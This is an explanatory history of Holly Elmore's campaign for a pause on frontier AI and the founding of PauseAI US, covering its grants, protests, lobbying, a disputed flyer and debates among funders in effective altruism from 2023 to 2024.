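# Holly Elmore's AI Pause Organizing and the Founding of PauseAI US

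## The July 2023 proposal and its first donors

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt the training of more capable AI systems until developers can show the systems are safe. Its founder, Holly Elmore, began the work alone in 2023. That July she asked for $85,000 on Manifund, a US charitable funding site where donors choose which published proposals to support. She wanted to spend six months organizing ordinary Americans to support a moratorium on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

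The idea of a pause had reached the wider public only a few months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. No major laboratory stopped, but the letter changed Elmore's plans. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* profile, she recalls seeing, after it came out, an approach that nobody was trying. She has also written that she took the word "pause" from the letter and that the polls that followed it encouraged her. Unlike the letter, she called for an indefinite pause, lasting until it was safe to resume.

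Elmore came to the subject from animal welfare. While doing a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, she organized for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. She then studied wild animal welfare at Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to EA. In her Manifund proposal, she wrote that she had stopped believing wild animal welfare was a promising cause, and so was ready to change causes when pausing AI came under serious discussion. She acknowledged that she lacked expertise in machine learning and AI safety, but she did not think an organizer needed much of it, since in her view the case for waiting did not depend on the technical details.

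Her proposal appeared just as Manifund was launching a regranting program, in which donors give budgets to people whose judgment they trust. Each of these regrantors decides alone where the money goes. Manifund opened with about $2 million to spend over six months, $1.5 million of it from one anonymous donor, and gave 14 regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each. Regrantors could seek out projects, or applicants could post a proposal and wait for a regrantor or an ordinary donor to respond, much as on Kickstarter. Manifund's staff checked that each grant was legal and fitted the charity's mission before sending money. The program's main appeal was speed, and Manifund expected most grants to take under two weeks. Applicants with unusual projects also had to convince only one regrantor, rather than a committee at a conventional foundation.

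### What Elmore proposed

Elmore thought AI safety lacked what she called "medium-information" voters, whom environmentalism has in large numbers. These are people who are not experts but who grasp the main issues, join the organizations and vote accordingly. She did not want to hand this group the problem of alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, because she considered it too complex for mass politics. She felt comfortable spreading the message "Pause until it's safe," partly because someone who only half understood it would be unlikely to demand anything harmful.

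To get from these voters to a law, Elmore wanted to bring a moratorium into the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians treat as acceptable to discuss. She hoped to do this by shifting the burden of proof. People were asking whether anyone had the right to interfere with AI progress, and she wanted them to ask instead why a company should be free to continue before showing that its product would be safe. She reasoned that politicians respond to voters. AI companies had far better access to politicians than safety advocates did, but she did not believe the companies could match broad public support. She left her methods open, listing an online forum, articles for the press, demonstrations, local political action and what she called stunts, such as suing AI laboratories for building weapons of mass destruction.

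Elmore's case relied heavily on opinion polls. On the GoFundMe page *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, a separate appeal she launched the same month, she cited polling in which just over half of the US public already favored a pause. But politicians have little reason to fear voters who support a pause and do nothing about it. Elmore seems to have seen this, since she wrote on the same page that she would have to build up the grassroots before demonstrations could work. In effect, she was asking for money to find out whether mild agreement could become organized pressure.

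She made the strategic case more bluntly in a comment under the proposal on Manifund (2023), using animal advocacy's distinction between the inside game, which is influence through access to officials and companies, and the outside game, which is influence through public pressure. Her example of the inside game was The Humane League, which negotiates with companies over matters such as the size of farm animals' cages. She argued that those negotiations succeed largely because louder groups, such as PETA and Direct Action Everywhere, state the strongest version of their beliefs in public and act on it. In her view, people in animal advocacy underrated how much they owed to these groups.

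Elmore thought AI safety was trying to influence AI companies from the inside without any pressure from outside, which left it at the mercy of industry. Several people had told her they were afraid that if they displeased AI companies, the companies would stop cooperating with their organizations or with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was then developing tests of AI models for dangerous abilities. She asked how good such tests could be if their designers had to avoid annoying the companies. She thought insiders should keep their relationships with the companies while someone without such ties took the risk of displeasing them. She had no such ties and offered to do it herself.

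This is persuasive as an account of incentives, and the reports of fear, if accurate, are what one would expect when an organization depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing. The animal analogy is weaker support. Elmore asserted that the cage campaigns depended on PETA and Direct Action Everywhere, but her comment offered no evidence for this. Her best evidence was the more recent March letter, which people in effective altruism were still calling unrealistic. In her view, it had put the companies on the defensive and shown that the public would listen.

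The $85,000 was mostly for Elmore's own living costs. She budgeted $50,000 for six months' salary in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which about $10,000 would go to self-employment tax. She set aside $10,000 for travel and another $10,000 for events, local transport, fees and supplies. The remaining $15,000 was a buffer, which she put at 20%, though it was about 21% of the other costs. The budget included no money for staff. She said she might found an organization within the six months if things went well.

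### The harms she listed herself

Manifund's form asks applicants how their project could do harm. Elmore named three ways, and answered them with varying degrees of confidence.

Elmore thought the most serious technical objection was hardware overhang. If a moratorium capped the computing power used for training while researchers kept improving algorithms, developers could apply all those improvements to much more computing power at once when the cap lifted. Capabilities would then jump instead of rising gradually, and might do so too fast for anyone to respond. She replied that she saw no better plan, because she did not believe researchers would solve alignment without more time. She added that governments could also police algorithmic progress, which would be harder but would become more conceivable as the idea of a moratorium spread. A limit on computing power alone would not answer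 the objection, so the campaign would have to win that limit and then extend it to algorithmic progress.

Another worry was that demanding something extreme would hurt the chances of moderate rules. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's more extreme groups can raise or lower support for its moderate ones. Elmore expected the effect to help, because she thought a group pushing on the edge of the Overton window generally makes milder proposals look reasonable. She presented this as her model of social change without arguing for it further, and research on radical flanks became part of the funding debate only in 2024. The idea has remained central to the case for her work. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its good effects will probably come from making moderate safety measures more achievable, whether or not anyone ever signs a treaty.

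The last harm was to honest reasoning. Some people in AI safety feared that once advocates began thinking about public relations, they would start believing whatever was convenient to say. Elmore answered that advocates could be entirely honest about a moratorium because the message was simple, and that this was why she would campaign on a pause and not on alignment. She then conceded much of the point, which is unusual in a funding application, writing that bringing the issue into politics might still have "many toxic effects".

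### Why political advocacy worried a charity

Manifund's more immediate problem with the proposal was tax law. It gives money through a 501(c)(3), the US form of charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Federal law restricts how much such a charity may lobby. A 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organization, may lobby without limit (Congressional Research Service, 2010), but its donors generally get no deduction.

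How much a 501(c)(3) may lobby depends on which of two tests it uses. The default test allows lobbying only as an insubstantial part of the charity's activities, and the Internal Revenue Service has never given an absolute figure for "insubstantial". According to the Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018), most tax practitioners regard 3% to 5% of overall activity as safe. Activity here includes volunteers' time and social media posts as well as spending, which makes the test awkward for a grassroots movement that relies on volunteers and social media.

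A charity can escape the vagueness by filing a one-page form to choose the spending test in section 501(h) of the tax code. The cap then follows a sliding scale:

| Yearly spending on the charity's purposes | Lobbying cap |
|---|---|
| Up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of the amount over $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of the amount over $1 million |
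| Over $1.5 million | $225,000 plus 5% of the amount over $1.5 million, up to a cap of $1 million |

A charity that spends $300,000 a year falls in the lowest band on the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* page, so it may spend up to 20% of that amount, or $60,000, on lobbying. It may use only a quarter of this allowance, or $15,000, for grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about particular legislation. Direct lobbying means approaching the legislators oneself. The charity would owe a 25% tax on any excess, according to Political Law Briefing (2026), so if it spent $25,000 on grassroots lobbying, it would owe $2,500.

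The law is thus strictest about the kind of lobbying that a popular movement does best. But telling people that AI is dangerous and that development should pause is generally not lobbying unless the speaker ties it to specific legislation. Most of what Elmore had in mind in July 2023 was permitted, since there was no moratorium bill to support. Asking people to call their senators, which she mentioned on GoFundMe, could count as lobbying as soon as there was one.

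If Manifund had chosen the 501(h) test and spent the whole $2 million of its first round in one year, it could have spent up to $250,000 on lobbying, including up to $62,500 on grassroots lobbying. Elmore's full $85,000 would have broken the grassroots limit only if nearly three quarters of it had gone to grassroots lobbying, which her budget made very unlikely. The default test sets no dollar limit, so Manifund could not have done this calculation under it. Some caution was understandable for a new charity in its first weeks of regranting.

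Elmore shared this worry, writing in her comment that the proposal might be out of scope for Manifund and that she was discussing this with its team. On July 7 she rewrote it to include only activities that a 501(c)(3) could fund, but warned that some might still count against Manifund's lobbying allowance. The GoFundMe appeal was partly a way around these restrictions, because they did not apply to people who gave to her directly, without a tax deduction.

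### The dispute over Manifund's endorsement

Manifund promoted the proposal while still working out how much of it the charity could fund. In a newsletter on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, Manifund's Austin Chen listed it as one of three favorite projects in need of money. The other two were a genetically modified bacterium to prevent tooth decay and electrical stunners for shrimp. Chen called Elmore's track record at Rethink Priorities and in Harvard's effective altruism group "stellar".

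A commenter named Zach, who described himself as a fan of Elmore, objected that her published research seemed typical. He did not know her work at Harvard and doubted that Chen did. Chen had also praised the launch of a GoFundMe as a sign of entrepreneurial spirit, but Zach did not think starting a fundraiser was evidence of success at anything. When someone called his comment needlessly aggressive, he explained that the newsletter was asking readers for money, and that one-sided requests for money made him uncomfortable.

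Chen asked what the disagreement came down to. He predicted that if donors funded Elmore, they would be happy a year later that they had. Zach replied that he had been talking about the evidence, not the forecast, but he also gave a forecast. He expected her mostly to fail, because most advocacy mostly fails, and he expected Chen still to think the grant had been reasonable when he made it. These positions are compatible, because a funder can knowingly back a project that is likely to fail. A high chance of failure therefore does not settle whether $85,000 was a good bet, but it does make an accurate description of the applicant more important, because the funder has little else to go on.

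Elmore then partly agreed with the critic. She had taken no offense and thought it important to question flattering impressions of people asking for grants. She "sort of" agreed about her research. She was proud of it but did not think it had been unusually impactful, and she expected her former manager to agree. She also appreciated Chen's confidence and saw nothing wrong in his having promoted her. Another reader argued that donors without time to check each description would be less likely to give if they suspected hype, and more likely to defer to Manifund later if its statements proved well calibrated. Chen called the complaint a "really weird nitpick" and stood by his summary.

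I think most readers of the proposal would agree with Zach, because Elmore's own application was more balanced than the advertisement for it. She listed projects at Harvard that had fizzled out. She described her main contribution there as steadiness in advising people, keeping up with paperwork and keeping the groups alive in quiet periods, which is a fair qualification for an organizer.

### Who paid

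Funding was slow on Manifund generally, not just for Elmore. A week into the program, regrantors had committed about $70,000 across six large grants. Chen blamed the slow pace on busy regrantors, slow write-ups and "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to go first. Elmore's page reportedly raised $5,310, about 6% of what she asked for, but this figure comes from an aggregator rather than Manifund and may be inaccurate.

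The only documented gift on the page is $2,500 from Joel Becker, whom Manifund had introduced as a new regrantor in the same newsletter. The ledger on Manifund's *Joel Becker* page shows it as his first grant, made from an opening budget of $50,000. His next two grants were larger, at $10,000 for coverage of China and AI and $7,200 for research on AI consciousness. Manifund had promised a written explanation for every regrant, but the ledger gives none for this one, and no statement of Becker's reasons or list of the page's other donors has been found. Becker later joined METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* cites him as a regrantor who turned out well.

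Elmore was already living on a one-time gift from Greg Colbourn, an individual donor who would give much more in 2024. The gift was meant to cover two months of her expenses. She did not publish the amount, but at the rates in her budget, two months would have cost about $17,000 in salary alone, or $28,000 with everything included. The GoFundMe raised $7,356 of its $10,000 goal from 33 donors, an average of about $223. Elmore later described gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 from donors who did not need a tax deduction and were connected with Giving What We Can, an organization whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Some of these may be the same gifts already mentioned, so adding all the amounts together could count them twice.

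The large sum came from Lightspeed Grants, a program that promised quick decisions on applications that would take an hour or two to write. Its deadline was July 6, the day before Elmore revised her proposal for Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), a major funder of AI safety groups, lists the award as "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement" at $88,900, in two installments of $69,900 and $19,000. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. The entry includes no reasons for the grant. The same list has two other grants with the same aim, $30,000 for a Colbourn moratorium project and $20,000 for PauseAI, the movement that had begun in the Netherlands. The three grants made up about 1.4% of the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended.

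Elmore's request nearly failed on the site where she made it, but a single grant from elsewhere then exceeded the full amount she had asked for by $3,900. Her public appeals mattered mainly because small gifts let her start before any institution had agreed to fund her. Not every institution agreed, and in a later, angry essay, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, had given her "nonsensical reasons" in 2023 for not exploring a pause. Lightspeed, by contrast, funded her as an individual without an organization. She has said that she needed that grant and the early gifts before she could apply to larger funders at all.

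## Protests and the founding of PauseAI US, 2023–2024

Elmore held her first protest about twelve weeks after asking for money on Manifund. On the afternoon of September 29, 2023, she and a small crowd gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to object to the company publishing its models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Elmore (2023) argued in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* that outsiders could therefore remove whatever safety measures Meta had built in. She wanted Meta to stop releasing weights before its models became more dangerous.

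That was a much narrower demand than a moratorium, and reporters liked it. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore recalled that she could barely handle the press interest. IEEE Spectrum's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI* treated the protest as part of a wider dispute over open AI models. Elmore suspected that many journalists already had complaints about Meta and that she had given them a chance to air them. Her interviewer had thought the turnout was ten, but she put it at 25, which is the only count.

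EA Forum users argued over the wording of her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*. One reader disputed that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe", arguing that the models of 2023 were far less dangerous than the ones most AI safety people feared. The reader also disliked a line accusing Meta of not being truly open source, which seemed inconsistent with demanding that Meta share less. Elmore conceded that the open-source point was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and removed it where she could, but she stood by "unsafe". A commenter who had worked in animal advocacy defended her, arguing that the public would only take in that Meta's AI work was bad, and that precision mattered later, when legislators were drafting a law.

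Elmore's second protest went less well. She ran it in San Francisco on October 21, eleven days before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as part of PauseAI's international day of demonstrations. The Dutch-founded movement had listed the Meta protest as "not officially PauseAI". In *TOMORROW*, Elmore (2023) promised seven locations in six countries, while PauseAI (2023) announced eight countries in its press release. The organizers wanted the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth and work toward a ban on superintelligent AI. Both announcements billed the day as the largest protest of its kind, but nobody seems to have published an attendance count for San Francisco.

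Elmore told The Inside View that the press had paid less attention than she expected. She was unsure why, but thought the novelty had worn off and that a group in a park addressing a summit in another country made a weak story. She chose OpenAI next partly because a protest outside a company's door would have an obvious opponent.

### The OpenAI protest and the "charter" error

Dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on February 12, 2024, as employees were leaving work, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. They urged the company's engineers to quit. Elmore had organized the protest with Sam Kirchner, who led a group called No AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. Elmore wanted a pause until developers could build AGI safely, while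 Kirchner did not want anyone to build it at all. PauseAI (2024) also listed coverage by Bloomberg and ReadWrite on its event page.

Elmore had planned a general protest about six weeks in advance. On January 10, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later the press reported that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client. She made ending that relationship the protest's "small ask", a specific demand tied to the news. The "big ask" was still a pause.

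While drafting the press release, Elmore quoted OpenAI's charter, which sets out its mission. She then began calling the usage policy the "charter" too, though that policy only tells customers what they may do with OpenAI's products. Her publicity therefore accused OpenAI of rewriting its founding principles to work with the military, when it had changed its terms for customers. Her volunteer proofreaders missed the mistake. She repeated it aloud several times, and has said that hearing herself do so half convinced her it was true.

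Elmore found the error before the protest and spent hours tracing where it had appeared. She replaced the word and added an asterisk explaining the change, but she could not reach people who had only seen a flyer. She told the protesters' group chat that changing a usage policy was much less serious than changing the charter. The protest went ahead with the same demand. She decided that her first employee would check all future publicity.

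Mikhail Samin, who had attended the protest, accepted in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that the "charter" error was an honest mistake and that Elmore had corrected it. But Samin objected that her announcement did not mention that OpenAI was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Nor did it mention that OpenAI's policy still forbade using its services to develop weapons. Samin added that the old policy would not have prevented a separate contract with the Pentagon, because it governed only the products OpenAI offered to the public.

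He had some evidence that people had misunderstood. Three participants told him the next day that they were surprised to learn what the work was, and three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they opposed military uses of AI. He proposed a good test for such publicity, which is whether knowing the details would make people more or less likely to attend. The press coverage partly supports his complaint. VentureBeat named the right document, so the correction had worked on that point, but it reported that the Pentagon had become a client without describing the work. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* did mention cybersecurity.

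Elmore at first thought Samin was attacking the mistake she had already fixed. She changed her view of the flyer after another commenter, Jason, explained how someone unfamiliar with the subject would read it. She had been too close to the issue to see that people would assume the work involved combat. She also said she should have cut the language implying that OpenAI was hypocritical. But she still thought the small ask was reasonable, because cybersecurity work could lead to other military work. She rejected the word "deceptive", which implies intent. Samin replied that he had warned her on January 31 that readers might be misled. She said she had found his criticisms confusing.

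Samin also wanted effective altruists to adopt stronger norms against unilateral action, so that others could examine plans like this one and advise against them. Elmore answered that PauseAI US was not an EA organization, did not need the movement's approval and would not submit to its mechanisms. She said she would hold it to her own standard of accuracy, which she admitted she had failed to meet. Another commenter thought this argument was how a community enforces its norms, and asked whether Samin wanted someone to vet every press release.

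Samin was right about the flyer, but his remedy suits Elmore's project poorly. She had asked donors to fund someone free to displease AI safety insiders and the companies they worked with, which would be hard to do while seeking the insiders' agreement. Still, the episode lost her some support. One commenter, who helped run the forum LessWrong and had attended an earlier protest, stayed away from this one because the messaging seemed deceptive. The commenter also worried that organizers would count anyone who came to a pause protest as a supporter of unrelated demands. Without outside review, PauseAI US needed someone inside to check its claims, but in February 2024 Elmore was still handling the press alone.

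### The break with Stop AI's founders

Her partnership with Kirchner did not last. Through PauseAI, Kirchner had met Guido Reichstadter, an activist with a long record of civil disobedience. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the two bonded over civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Elmore told Goldman (2026) that she "kicked them out" because they had wanted to break the law. Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which grew out of No AGI, in 2024. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that police arrested Reichstadter and two other members in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

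PauseAI US gave its fullest account of the break in November 2025, when it had strong reason to stress its distance from Stop AI. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that OpenAI had just told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from a former Stop AI member. Stop AI identified the man as Kirchner and said it had expelled him that week for assaulting a colleague. PauseAI US said in its statement that Stop AI's two founders had left to start their own group because PauseAI US's leaders would not let them do things like chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. UnHerd's account supports the claim that they disagreed over tactics. The claim that Elmore expelled the two, rather than refusing to allow such tactics until they left, relies on her own account.

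The same statement described the group's rules for protests. Volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers check signs and turn away any with words or images that might suggest violence, such as blood. They also assign one volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. These rules make PauseAI US tamer than some of the groups Elmore had held up as models in 2023. Direct Action Everywhere, for example, is best known for entering farms without permission and taking animals out. By her own theory of radical flanks, a group like Stop AI could have made PauseAI US look more reasonable. She still kept the outside game within the law, and the alleged threat shows how a closer association with Stop AI might have harmed her.

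### From one organizer to an organization

The international side of the movement organized the next large protest, held in thirteen countries on May 13, 2024, a week before a second AI summit, in Seoul. Joep Meindertsma had put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The 2024 protesters wanted governments to regulate AI companies and freeze the development of new frontier models until the companies agreed to submit them to thorough safety evaluations. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) put the London crowd at about 20. PauseAI (2024) listed San Francisco among the locations, but no attendance count for it has turned up. Thirteen is many countries for a movement a year old, though if London was typical,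 the protests drew a few hundred people in total.

Early in 2024, Elmore told The Inside View that she was incorporating PauseAI US, which became a separate legal entity from the international organization, PauseAI Global. She said the main reason for the separation was lobbying, since a group that lobbies in the United States has to follow US law closely. When Michael Dickens, a donor, asked on Manifund which of the two he should support, Elmore replied that Global was ideally an incubator for national groups, which would run most of the programs (PauseAI US, 2024). She acknowledged that Global had the better website and the larger online community.

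Elmore also said she thought her own organization was better run, though she admitted she was biased. Global had no full-time employees, and Meindertsma was running a company at the same time. He wanted to pay stipends to volunteers, some of whom held leadership positions, while Elmore wanted to hire staff to direct volunteers in a fixed program of protests and grassroots lobbying. In 2024 she described the two organizations' roles as complementary and wanted donors to fund both fully, but the organizations broke with each other in 2026.

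PauseAI US had three full-time employees by November 2024, including Elmore. Felix De Simone, the organizing director, had worked on state environmental campaigns and helped lead the effective altruism group at the University of Chicago. He moved into lobbying in Washington that August. Lee Green, who had more than twenty years of consulting experience, had just joined as director of operations to take over administration and legal compliance. Elmore had helped fund this growth by going without salary until the organization had a legal way to pay her, and it still owed her the money.

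Until the IRS recognized PauseAI US as a charity, Manifund, an established charity, acted as its fiscal sponsor and accepted tax-deductible gifts on its behalf. Legally, donors gave to Manifund, which kept 5% and passed on the rest. Austin Chen explained that the fee applied to every donation PauseAI US received, including those made outside Manifund's site. Ordinary projects on the site paid no fee. PauseAI US kept its own books and prepared its own taxes, and it ended the arrangement once it had 501(c)(3) status.

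Elmore had also applied for 501(c)(4) status for a sister body, the PauseAI US Action Fund, so that it could raise unrestricted lobbying money. She was in no hurry because both Manifund and PauseAI US had opted for the spending test, and she expected the lobbying it allowed to be enough for a while.

With staff in place, PauseAI US called a protest at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for November 22, 2024. It advertised the protest with its general demand for a pause in frontier training. No turnout figure or press report has been found for this protest, which was the last of the period and the least documented.

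### Lobbying in Washington and California

By November 2024, De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices from both parties, favoring members of committees that deal with technology. He planned to meet more than 50 others over the next six months and to hold briefings for congressional staff on extinction risk, a pause and international coordination. In his account for PauseAI US, many offices had never heard that people might lose control of an AI system. He found them more receptive to this concern than one might expect, and occasionally even to a pause.

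De Simone adapted the case to his audience by calling a pause "pro-safe innovation", comparing it with the regulation of aviation and nuclear power, and avoiding jargon. His main concern was the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. He told staff to think of superintelligence as a doomsday device that would endanger everyone, whoever built it, rather than a weapon that one country could control. To show that a treaty was feasible, he pointed to nuclear agreements and ways of checking compliance, such as tracking chips and detecting large training runs.

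One prospective donor asked what PauseAI US added, since the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety were already talking to policymakers. De Simone answered that those groups focused on domestic regulation, while PauseAI US argued for a treaty. Elmore added that its authority came from grassroots support rather than prestige. That would set the group apart if the support were large, but crowds of a few dozen were weak evidence for her claim.

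De Simone ran regular workshops on the group's Discord server, where volunteers drafted emails and letters to officials. During the hearings on SB 1047, a California bill to impose safety requirements on developers of the most expensive AI models, volunteers emailed and called state legislators. PauseAI US also worked with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and with the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil was developing a ballot initiative to make AI companies strictly liable for harm, but it still needed funders.

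The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. PauseAI US did not report how many letters its volunteers sent or name a legislator they had persuaded, and much larger groups were campaigning for the same bill. De Simone did not identify a congressional office that had changed its position or acted after a meeting. Three months of first conversations could hardly have produced a law, but they may have introduced some staff to an idea they had not considered. The only evidence for this is De Simone's own impression, which he gave while his employer was asking for donations.

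## The 2024 funding gap and the case for paying for protest

In November 2024, Elmore told the EA Forum that PauseAI US would run out of money at the end of the year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, had paid for her largest grant in 2023, had given the group several speculation grants. *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work* describes these as fast awards that volunteers with their own budgets make outside SFF's main process. Neither Elmore nor SFF seems to have published the amounts. She had expected more from the main round, but it gave her nothing, and she subtitled her Manifund appeal "SFF main round did us dirty!"

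According to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $19.86 million, well above its earlier forecast of $5 million to $15 million. Twelve recommenders, working in three groups, each estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. Applicants with a speculation grant, including PauseAI US, qualified for consideration by all three groups.

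SFF did support political work, recommending $1.62 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies, and $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy. The announcement includes no reasons for rejections. Elmore said in November that she was still waiting for feedback, and she does not seem to have published any since.

### Twelve donations

PauseAI US asked donors for $150,000 to operate until mid-2025. It budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, about $24,000 for operating costs and $7,500 to $15,000 for events, a total of $291,500 to $299,000. Half a year would cost almost exactly what it asked for, leaving no reserve. Protests are cheap, and events made up at most about 5% of the budget. Donors were mainly paying three people to organize protests, recruit volunteers and lobby.

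The public ledger for PauseAI US lists twelve donations totaling exactly $100,000. Greg Colbourn gave $90,000 as a single bitcoin, Michael Dickens gave $5,000, and the other ten gifts, of $50 to $1,500 each, totaled another $5,000. PauseAI US said the total was more than a third of its costs for 2025, which is true before Manifund's 5% fee but slightly too high after it. Without Colbourn's gift, the fundraiser would have covered less than two weeks of the group's costs.

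The ledger probably leaves out some of Dickens's money. In a comment on *Where I am donating in 2024*, Colbourn thanked him for $30,000 that would bring PauseAI US to $125,000, five-sixths of its target. If Dickens gave the $25,000 missing from the ledger directly, Colbourn's share falls from 90% to 72%.

One person's decision determined whether PauseAI US could keep its staff. Elmore's fallback was to shrink the organization to herself, earning enough to live in the Bay Area, and rebuild later. She thought the legal and administrative work would survive, but the lobbying program depended on an employee she would have had to let go. The reliance on Colbourn also fits awkwardly with her claim to grassroots support, since the ledger lists fewer gifts than her GoFundMe received in 2023.

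### Why the donors gave

Colbourn thought humanity was unlikely to survive the next five to ten years without a global moratorium. He saw little progress on alignment, even in theory, and was disappointed that the large AI safety funders still put most of their money into technical work. "There's no point being rich when the world ends," he wrote, urging other millionaires to give similar amounts. He planned to give about as much to PauseAI Global. Elmore was less pessimistic, and told another prospective donor that the case for her work did not depend on doom being imminent.

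*Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024) reached a similar conclusion more tentatively, using a rough model to compare donations to alignment research with donations to policy work. Dickens assumed that solving alignment has an unknown price, so a donation to research matters only if it lifts total spending over that price. His median guesses were that alignment would cost $100 billion to solve and that the world would spend $1 billion. Both guesses were so uncertain that spending might still be enough, which gave research donations some value. But policy work came out about three times as cost-effective, and more than a thousand times with somewhat more pessimistic inputs. Research came out ahead if researchers had close to an even chance of solving alignment without government help.

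Dickens called his numbers made up and said he had decided to fund policy before building the model. The model is still useful for showing that the choice depends mostly on how likely researchers are to succeed unaided. It cannot show whether PauseAI US did its work well. Dickens had written earlier in the year that PauseAI was the "only game in town for public advocacy" and that it was too early to judge its work, but he considered it a good bet.

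Dickens had more doubts about the lobbying than the protests, and asked why he should expect De Simone to be good at it. De Simone replied that he had met with about 60 state legislative offices during campaigns for a clean energy law in Massachusetts and a pollinator law in California, and that both had passed. Dickens also wished he could give to one combined PauseAI and let it divide the money. Since he could not, he leaned toward the American group because most of the big AI companies were in the United States.

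A third donor, Jason, thought public advocacy and calls for a pause were underfunded, partly because of funders' ideology. He liked PauseAI's willingness to talk about job losses, which voters understand more easily than extinction. He thought this would be critical to changing public opinion, though some funders might find it less appealing. He later increased his gift because PauseAI US was doing well in a vote on the EA Forum, which he took as a sign of broad support.

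### The Donation Election

The vote was the forum's annual Donation Election, in which users rank charities and the top three share a fund. Elmore campaigned for PauseAI US, arguing that a small political group shut out of many charitable funding sources needed the money more than an established animal welfare fund did. PauseAI US lost to Rethink Priorities (where Elmore used to work), the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Shrimp Welfare Project (Tremlett, 2024, *2024 Donation Election Results*).

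PauseAI US was among the top three runners-up. Of 485 voters, 43 ranked it first, compared with 32 for Rethink Priorities and 36 for the Shrimp Welfare Project. But only 166 ranked it at all, while 249 ranked Rethink Priorities and 260 ranked the Shrimp Welfare Project. Each round of counting eliminated the charity with the fewest first choices and moved its voters to their next choice, so a charity also needed support from voters who preferred others.

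PauseAI US also had determined opponents. A commenter on the *2024 Donation Election Results* looked at the 44 people who had ranked every charity and found that ten put PauseAI US last, twice as many as for any other charity. The commenter thought most of the variation in last-place rankings was noise, but suspected that a sizable minority considered the group harmful. Jason was right that it had the most support of any group working on extinction risks, though the final count makes that support look more intense than broad. Losing cost PauseAI US little, since the winners each received between $7,844 and $9,484, enough to fund it for ten to twelve days.

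### Why the large funders stayed away

Under her election appeal, Elmore added that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". She did not say what they were or who had given them to her. Dickens's harsher explanation was that Open Philanthropy preferred groups that behaved respectably and played down extinction, and did not want to fund anyone working against AI companies. He distrusted its judgment enough that, as a rule of thumb, he avoided any group it had funded.

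Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, gave a different account in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Speaking for himself, he wrote that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly, because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. But he thought public argument could achieve only a limited amount while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He called it possibly necessary but "far from sufficient". In his view, most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips, had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. To answer doubts about Open Philanthropy's independence from the industry, he also posted examples of its staff and grantees criticizing AI companies, although two of the people he listed turned out not to be grantees.

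Muehlhauser did not mention PauseAI, so his comments cannot confirm or refute Elmore's statement. They do suggest that a funder could reject her without any loyalty to AI companies, because it believed that quiet work by insiders produces most of the results. Concern for reputation may also have played a part. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, but the money came largely from Good Ventures, a foundation with its own preferences. Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-center advocacy on AI. One of his critics argued that Good Ventures' concern for its reputation also influenced what Open Philanthropy recommended.

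When someone asked Elmore whether other donors should treat SFF's rejection as a warning, a commenter replied that major funders in effective altruism had invested in the companies a pause would hurt. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and had also invested in Anthropic. Elmore believed he let others choose the grants because of this conflict of interest, but she thought those people might also be more biased toward industry than they realized. Another commenter, whom she accepted as better informed, said Tallinn delegated mostly for reasons unrelated to conflicts of interest.

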